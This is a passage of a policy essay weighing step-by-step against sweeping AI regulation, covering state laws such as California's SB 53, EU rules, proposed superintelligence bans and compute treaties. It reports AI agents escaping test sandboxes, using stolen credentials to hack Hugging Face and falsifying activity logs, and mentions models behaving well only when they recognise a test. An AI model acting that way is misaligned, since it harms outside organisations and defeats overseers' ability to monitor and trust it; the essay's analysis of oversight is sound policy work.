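None of Weick's examples could have ended civilisation. The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, reached a similar conclusion about technologies that could in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He argued that industrial countries had eased the strains of new technology for two centuries by spreading over more territory, but had now run out of room. He also argued that a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a defence.

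Von Neumann called banning the most dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy keeps them apart for only about five years. Rivals would gain from cheating, so only a world authority could enforce a ban, and a world able to set one up would already have solved its international problems. He also thought that industrial society would refuse such restraint until disaster had struck. He thought abolishing war would be better, but the revulsion against war that followed the First World War had not survived the next serious crisis, twenty years later. He concluded that the remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

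Von Neumann was too pessimistic about bans. The partial test ban of 1963 and the Montreal Protocol each stopped a particular practice without a world government. But he was right that people's first guesses about a new technology are usually wrong, as his own were. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that countries would probably be intervening in the climate on a scale difficult to imagine. A sweeping treaty based on those forecasts would have governed technologies that never arrived.

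In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney applies the idea to AI and gives a recent example of a wrong first guess. Two or three years ago, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people want. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can also teach models how to evade safety measures. A government that had required developers to include it would now have to reverse that rule.

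"Correct" is the hardest condition to meet in von Neumann's phrase. Watney, head of public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, credits the nuclear era with an international inspection agency, a treaty against the spread of weapons and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. But governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban tests in the atmosphere, and they also made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation. At least twice, avoiding nuclear war depended on a different Soviet officer's judgement. Humanity's survival is poor evidence that the method was safe, because hardly anyone would be left to assess it if either officer had decided differently. Von Neumann's hope that people would cope because they had coped before has the same flaw. He also asked whether they could adjust fast enough, but did not really answer. Watney suspects that AI may not allow a decade of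 trial and error.

### How small wins add up

Weick was rather vague about how scattered wins become a large change. Catrien Termeer and Art Dewulf, two Dutch scholars of public administration, try to be more specific in *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox of governing wicked problems* (2018). Wicked problems, such as climate change, have no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can declare them solved. This makes progress hard to judge, because however much a government does, it could always have done more. Termeer and Dewulf therefore suggest that evaluators look for small wins, check whether anything is helping those wins accumulate, and feed what they learn back into policy so that new wins can start.

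They still need a way to tell a small win from a trivial one. Silvius, Hoogstra and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the transformative potential of circular agriculture initiatives*, use five tests that Termeer developed with another colleague, Tamara Metze:

1. The initiative has a finished result, not just a promise.
2. It contributes demonstrably to a stated public goal.
3. It breaks with existing routines and beliefs.
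4. It has met real obstacles and overcome them.
5. It combines technical change with social change.

Silvius and colleagues treat each test as a matter of degree. One of their examples is Kipster, a Dutch egg company whose hens eat leftovers from the food industry. Its founders couldn't get a bank loan in time for their first farm, so they found private investors, and the supermarket chain Lidl agreed in advance to buy the eggs. After the farm succeeded, a bank financed the second one.

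Termeer and her colleagues describe three ways a win like this can grow. It spreads when it gets larger or is repeated, as when Kipster signed a contract to supply an American supermarket chain. It deepens when it becomes more radical. Kipster's founders learned more about how intelligent hens are, began to doubt whether anyone should keep them for eggs, and are now investing in a vegan egg. It broadens when it connects with other fields. For example, Kipster is exploring ways to return manure to the land that produced the leftovers.

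These tests are stricter than Weick's. He praises the activist Saul Alinsky, who persuaded a demoralised neighbourhood to picket for infant medical care that he knew the authorities would grant if anyone asked. The protest gave people confidence, but it overcame no obstacle, so it would fail the fourth test. The stricter standard is more useful for AI because a company can announce a safety measure without giving anything up.

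Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (2017), in *Transformational change*, also give a reason to expect large plans to disappoint. Reformers usually want change that is deep, wide and quick, but Termeer and colleagues think they can have at most two of the three. Deep change requires people to question their habits. This takes time, and no central office can make everyone do it at once, so a quick change across a whole country will be superficial. This is a judgement based on studies of organisations, and it may apply less to AI than to farming. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a rule to stop them would not have to change the habits of millions of people.

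Small wins can also fail to add up. *Small wins for grand challenges*, by Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken, examines 17 initiatives to remove plastic pollution in the Netherlands. The initiatives' successes reinforced one another but were generally too weak to change established practice, because policymakers gave the initiatives little support. Existing institutions were the hardest obstacle. In this case at least, local successes needed help from people with the power to change the rules.

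### Where small steps go wrong

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror complained that Lindblom had given officials a respectable excuse for doing very little. Dror thought the branch method suited a government only if its present policies were broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the available means of dealing with it were changing slowly. The problems AI poses are changing far too quickly for the method to suit them, and the means of dealing with them are probably changing too quickly as well.

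Lindblom answered in 1979 that small steps don't have to be slow. Ten yearly cuts of 10% leave about 35% of a pollutant, while a reform that halves it once a decade leaves 50%. He also blamed inertia on the many groups that can veto a change, and those groups would resist a large proposal even harder. His reply doesn't solve the problem of drift, because a government that reacts to each new complaint can take dozens of quick steps and end up where it began. For this reason, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni wanted to combine small steps with occasional broad reviews, which he called mixed scanning.

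Small steps can also lead to a local optimum, a position that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists further away. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. Sweden could not switch gradually, because roads with a tenth of drivers on the other side would have been far more dangerous than either arrangement. After four years of preparation, the whole country switched on one morning in September. Lindblom admitted that his method could miss an excellent policy because no chain of small steps led to it. Governments can prepare for such a change in stages, as Sweden did, but they have to make the change itself all at once. A pause in AI development may also have to happen all at once if each company would stop only when all the others did.

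A symbolic win can also reduce the pressure for real change. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) report six experiments on support for climate policies. When the options included a painless measure, which put households on green electricity unless they opted out, support for a carbon tax fell. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the painless measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. So it helps to publish honest estimates of what a small win has achieved. Weick recommends nearly the reverse. He values small wins partly because they encourage people to interpret events as favourably as possible, which may keep campaigners motivated but is a bad habit for a safety regulator.

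The most serious objection to taking small steps with AI is that some problems give no warning until it is too late. CFCs came into use around 1930, and for more than forty years nobody suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. Regulators who judged each step by its visible results would have had no reason to stop. But in 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, gave the first warning by working out what CFCs should do in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole. Good theory can therefore replace feedback from actual harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI researchers have no theory as reliable as atmospheric chemistry, and so far that seems to be true.

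### The conditions small steps need

James C. Scott, who studied failed government plans, advised governments to "take a small step, stand back, observe" before planning the next one. *Some behavioral aspects of energy descent*, an article on how people might adapt to scarcer energy, recommends this even when the situation is urgent and the stakes are high. The advice is sound only if governments can learn something by observing and have time to do so. Incremental government depends on four conditions, each of which is in some doubt for AI.

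| Condition | What it requires | Why it is doubtful for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People can see the result of a step and trace it to a cause | A model may behave well only because it recognises a test |
| Survivable errors | After the worst likely mistake, people can still correct it | Nobody could correct a successful AI takeover |
| Time to repeat | People can finish one round of correction before the problem has changed | Companies may release stronger models before regulators have dealt with the last ones |
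| Steps that add up | Gains last and make later gains easier | Competition may undo one company's precautions |

A problem has to meet all four conditions, because even plentiful feedback doesn't help after a fatal error. AI problems differ in which conditions they meet. Fraud and biased hiring software meet them fairly well, since victims can complain and courts can order a remedy. During the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could correct mistakes for years, but their corrections might not be enough to stop it. A takeover by AI systems that hide their aims might meet none of the conditions. A government could therefore sensibly use small steps for some of these dangers and a large measure for others.

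A large plan is not automatically better when the conditions for small steps to work are not met. If nobody can tell whether a safety test works, the designers of a treaty or a state-run project cannot tell either, and their mistakes will affect more people. A large measure has the advantage when it supplies something that small steps lack. For example, a pause might give researchers time to improve their tests, and a binding international rule might stop competitors from undoing each other's precautions.

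## The record of step-by-step AI regulation

Governments have a short record of regulating AI step by step. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California's first law on the most powerful AI models took effect in January 2026. The fullest argument for continuing step by step is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

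### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI, though "normal" in his sense, may change the world as much as electricity did. He expects this to take decades, because so much has to go right before a new capability becomes useful across the economy. On this view, ordinary government has time to work.

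Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that drastic measures would make AI more dangerous. They mean nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build models or banning open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh controls to stop powerful AI from spreading. A few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers could study the models closely, and if a model leaked, society would have few other defences.

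Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. To guard against bioweapons, for example, a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also stop a terrorist who had never used AI. They also support transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and argue that these help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that encouraging open models and more competition is a gamble, because it would spread the means of defence but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and stay ready to change course, though a government can't easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

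Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analyses based on the probability of catastrophe, because there are no past cases or precise models from which to estimate it. They compare a takeover by misaligned AI to an asteroid that astronomers estimated in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would hit, and Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly resolve the uncertainty about AI. But the astronomers lost nothing by waiting a few weeks to measure again, whereas companies keep building stronger models while researchers investigate.

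Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Thompson accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They have little objection to voluntary tests before release, and they call export controls on chips modest. But they want supporters of stronger controls to say where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every model release or restrict researchers' travel. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had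 released some. Courts and officials later undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have handled incremental policy badly. By May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, on which both camps agree. Building resilience requires Congress, many agencies, hospitals and power companies to act together, while a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. Incremental steps might therefore not be taken even if they are the better policy.

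### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new AI laws think existing laws are enough. Anyone who causes harm can already be taken to court, where a judge assesses an actual injury rather than predicting future ones. A company that expects to pay for damage also has a reason to prevent it, and it knows its product better than any regulator.

The best example for this view is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, filed on 16 November 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state reportedly relies on general law, claiming that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

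Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to assess every risk beforehand, but they note that causes are hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products. A bigger problem is that no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected payout is at most $10 billion, or 1% of its value. Liability therefore gives the company only a hundredth of the incentive it should have to avoid the accident, and none if the accident would leave no courts to make it pay.

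A prosecutor also has to find out what happened. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". Lawsuits would work better alongside rules that make companies report accidents.

### The critics' evidence from 2026

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The July attack closely resembles this example, because OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to do better on a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure how well they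 could hack. The agents found an unknown flaw in the one internal service with a route to the internet, and carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face within hours. One of the models involved had not yet gone on sale, so slow adoption did not prevent the harm.

Anthropic said in July that its Claude models, like OpenAI's, had left their test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

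Supporters of an incremental approach can reply that Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. On the rapid gains in AI hacking, they can fairly point out that automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people for years, and that these tools helped defenders more than attackers even though anyone could download them. Biology may be different. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), argues that attackers have a strong advantage there and could do much greater harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. This gives governments several places to intervene, provided they act before AI makes the remaining steps easier.

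### What legislatures have enacted

California's legislature first passed a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies and a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

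California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But according to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard. A company has to explain whether and how it manages the risk, but can choose the method. An earlier draft also required yearly outside audits, which the final law left out.

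New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design, with the differences that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, safety plans and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
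| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states' laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Companies may well apply the rules nationwide as a result.

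The Illinois audit is the most important addition, but its purpose is narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether a company has complied with the law, which mostly means whether it has followed its own plan. A company with a weak plan could pass. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would be making very subjective judgements without any national standard. It has a point, though a standard is more likely to develop once auditors start doing these audits.

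The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Some of these duties now start in December 2027 and the rest in August 2028. The delay affects everyday harms more than catastrophic ones. Lawmakers still acted quickly against one abuse that almost everybody condemned, using the same amendment to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026.

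### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules, so far without a statute. The Senate had already rejected a broad override of state AI laws 99 to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) notes. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state laws.

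Pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law without a court ruling. The state passed a law in 2024 on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important testing requirements.

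Congress might instead limit state laws in exchange for new federal rules. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development while requiring audits of large developers every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and that both the freeze and the audits would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. Trahan now wants federal rules to set a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. Depending on its final wording, a federal law could extend the states' progress to the whole country or stop it.

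### What governments have enforced

The July attack was the first serious test of SB 53, and OpenAI did not have to report it. An official at California's emergency services office told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must report deception by a model only if the deception happens outside a test designed to draw it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

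A lawyer could argue the opposite, since the agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the state read the law narrowly, and Illinois's law contains nearly the same definition. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped if the events did not trigger it.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and has an interest in saying so, but the audits in SB 1047 might have brought outside inspectors into OpenAI earlier. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

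At least one watchdog group has made a public accusation. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a programming model without safeguards that its own published plan required (Fortune, 2026). SB 53 gave the group a basis for the accusation, even though the law sets no standard of its own. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known, and neither is the number of incident reports or risk summaries that companies have filed. New York's law and the main parts of Illinois's have not yet taken effect, and Illinois's first public report on incidents is not due until January 2029.

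The European record is also thin. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europe has much the same gap as California, because lawmakers in both places wrote rules mainly for models that companies release, and these agents caused damage before release.

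The strongest enforcement to date is California's lawsuit, which followed a formal investigation and a subpoena to OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on the lawsuit yet.

### What has changed companies' behaviour

The clearest change is that outsiders can now see more. But when METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The two groups also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or how well it had responded, Mission Local reports.

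The arrangements since then go further. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to let in assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called this "at least some form of embedded evaluators", which seems about right. Both companies acted voluntarily, and it is too early to know whether an embedded evaluator will stop a dangerous test or publish something the company would rather hide.

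According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. The state laws do little to prevent this. In Illinois, for example, a company that changes its safety plan will have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it is still allowed to weaken the plan.

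Nobody has shown that any of these laws has reduced the number or severity of AI accidents. Comparing accident counts from before and after a law took effect would be misleading, because better reporting makes accidents look more common and the models keep getting more capable. Researchers would need the number of escapes per test at companies covered by the rules and at similar companies that aren't, and no such figures are public.

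### Whether one win has led to the next

Weick predicted that a small win would attract allies and make another win easier. The state laws fit this fairly well. New York copied California within months, and Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped. The Illinois House passed its bill 110 to 0, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Bills in Congress would go further. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

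Amodei's June essay describes the same progress from a company's point of view. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so detailed rules could easily have missed the worst risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, to gather evidence for better rules later.

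He now thinks the time for those rules has come, and he bases his proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Independent experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only because of those four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. This power is much larger than any in SB 53, but its scope is clear. Blocking a release would not prevent an accident like the July attack, because it does nothing about a model that escapes during a test. His proposals for stronger security and prompt incident reports would matter more for such accidents.

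Weick's account fits the order of events better than it fits their causes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 was meant to solve this dilemma by making companies produce evidence. But the evidence that changed minds in 2026 came mostly from other sources. Amodei cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and the public learned of the July attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI. A month later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that companies would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links the request to the attack. Earlier laws may have made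 the next step easier to draft, but a shock seems to have done more to create demand for it.

There have also been steps backwards. Colorado replaced its law, Illinois delayed its main duties from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was still in the legislature, and four companies weakened their promises to pause. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead. That is a guess, but Amodei also thinks current policy is at least a year behind the technology. He accepts that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps quite soon, and that governments would then need harsher measures. But he advises them to regulate the dangers emerging today and only prepare for the later ones.

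## Bans, pauses and treaties on advanced AI

Some legislators and campaigners want governments to impose now, rather than only prepare, the harsh measures that Amodei describes. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Several groups have written similar demands into draft laws and treaties.

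Even if superintelligence would be deadly, justifying a treaty also requires showing that it is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two claims far less fully than for the danger. The case for a treaty therefore depends heavily on the details of the drafts.

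### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before introducing it. Their first summary, on 3 September 2026, proposed banning AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that standard. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers only systems that beat people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

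The temporary pause has a more precise trigger. As Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

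This gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who supported the pause could leave a few posts empty, and one who opposed it could quickly appoint people who would write weak rules.

The bill's treatment of "precursor characteristics" is less clear. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems that display them, but the bill's official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because a strict ban on AI that can deceive people could cover products now on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already falsified some of their logs.

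People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But officials might be unable to destroy a system that could overpower humanity, so the law would depend almost entirely on its earlier controls.

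Conservative critics worry about how much power the bill would give the federal government. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that politicians could misuse an agency that decides which AI systems may go ahead. It also cites losses at the Postal Service and the railway company Amtrak, which are weak evidence about a safety regulator. Its worry about misuse is better founded, because an agency that grants charters could favour a president's friends.

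### The British bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, in the House of Commons. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a British ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted before Sobel introduced it, depends on what a system could do to the state. A superintelligence is an AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Nobody could safely test for that directly, so most of the draft deals with three kinds of precursor:

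- **Resources**, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, what for.
- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when an AI can do these with little human direction.
- **Accelerants**, beginning with AI systems that do AI research without a person approving each main stage in advance.

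The offences are much broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Deliberately making a material improvement in a precursor skill would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A company that trained a model to break into computers in order to find and fix their weaknesses might therefore be committing a crime. Automating AI research would also be an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and courts would normally have to order that the models involved be destroyed.

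The draft also contains some safeguards. Inspectors could not enter private homes, and the government could use the information it collected only to apply or enforce the law. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament every six months why their rules on precursor skills were adequate and no stricter than necessary. In an emergency, they could order a company to stop an activity even if it had broken no rule, but each order would lapse after six months unless they renewed it and gave Parliament their reasons. The ban itself has no end date. Oddly, a minister could add a computing supplier to the register by giving it notice but would need Parliament's approval to remove it.

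The bill would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, so it could do little about most of the leading AI companies. Sobel accepts in PoliticsHome that it may not produce an international agreement on its own, but it would require the government to seek one and to hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence research institute, argues that other countries should be willing to join because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Countries would be willing for that reason only if their leaders believed they would lose control, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

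More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was due to be debated next on 13 November but was unlikely to get much further. The subject has still gained attention. Later that month, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

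### Draft treaties

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has argued for a treaty since at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, proposes prohibiting anyone from training AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power. The proposal borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that Miotti co-wrote, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

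MIRI's version is the most detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three levels of control over training:

| Computing operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and only listed techniques |
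| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The main limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar pause, low enough to have ruled out some models that anyone can already download. One is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations, but people could go on using them. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and set them low because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

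The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect every large group of them. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own enough chips to be affected. Member states would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. They would start with export controls against countries outside the agreement and sanctions against violators, but could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project. That phrase could cover sabotage or military force. If the violator had nuclear weapons, responding would be very risky.

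The halt could last for decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global supervision. The first two conditions are hard to reconcile with the Yudkowsky–Soares argument that good results from weak systems prove little about strong ones. If that argument is right, researchers who can study only weak systems may never produce evidence good enough to end the halt, unless they develop a much better theory of how AI minds work.

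### Controls inside the chips

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *How to not build AGI* (2025) that governments must prohibit some AI, mainly runaway development towards superintelligence, and manage powerful general systems. Prohibitions need clear definitions and usually have to be international, because a company can move abroad to escape a local ban. Managing systems involves more grey areas, so it requires capable institutions. Aguirre also wants to build some of the controls into hardware, and his wider plan limits training to 10²⁷ operations and running a model to 10²⁰ operations a second. These limits are far looser than MIRI's.

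Many phones already use secure hardware to ensure they install only approved software. Aguirre suggests using similar features in AI chips to confirm where a chip is, restrict which other chips it can connect to, and limit how fast a model runs. A regulator could also license a fixed amount of computing at a time. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop until the regulator renewed it.

Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run would make it easy to shut down a dangerous system, and would require much less surveillance of people than a search for hidden laboratories. But unlike the licences, the regulator's power would not expire by default. Whoever controlled the licences could also switch off a political opponent's computers, so the choice of regulator matters at least as much as the quality of the chips.

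### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei takes a position between these proposals and ordinary regulation. He wants companies to slow down without halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training methods as well as its finished models.
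2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

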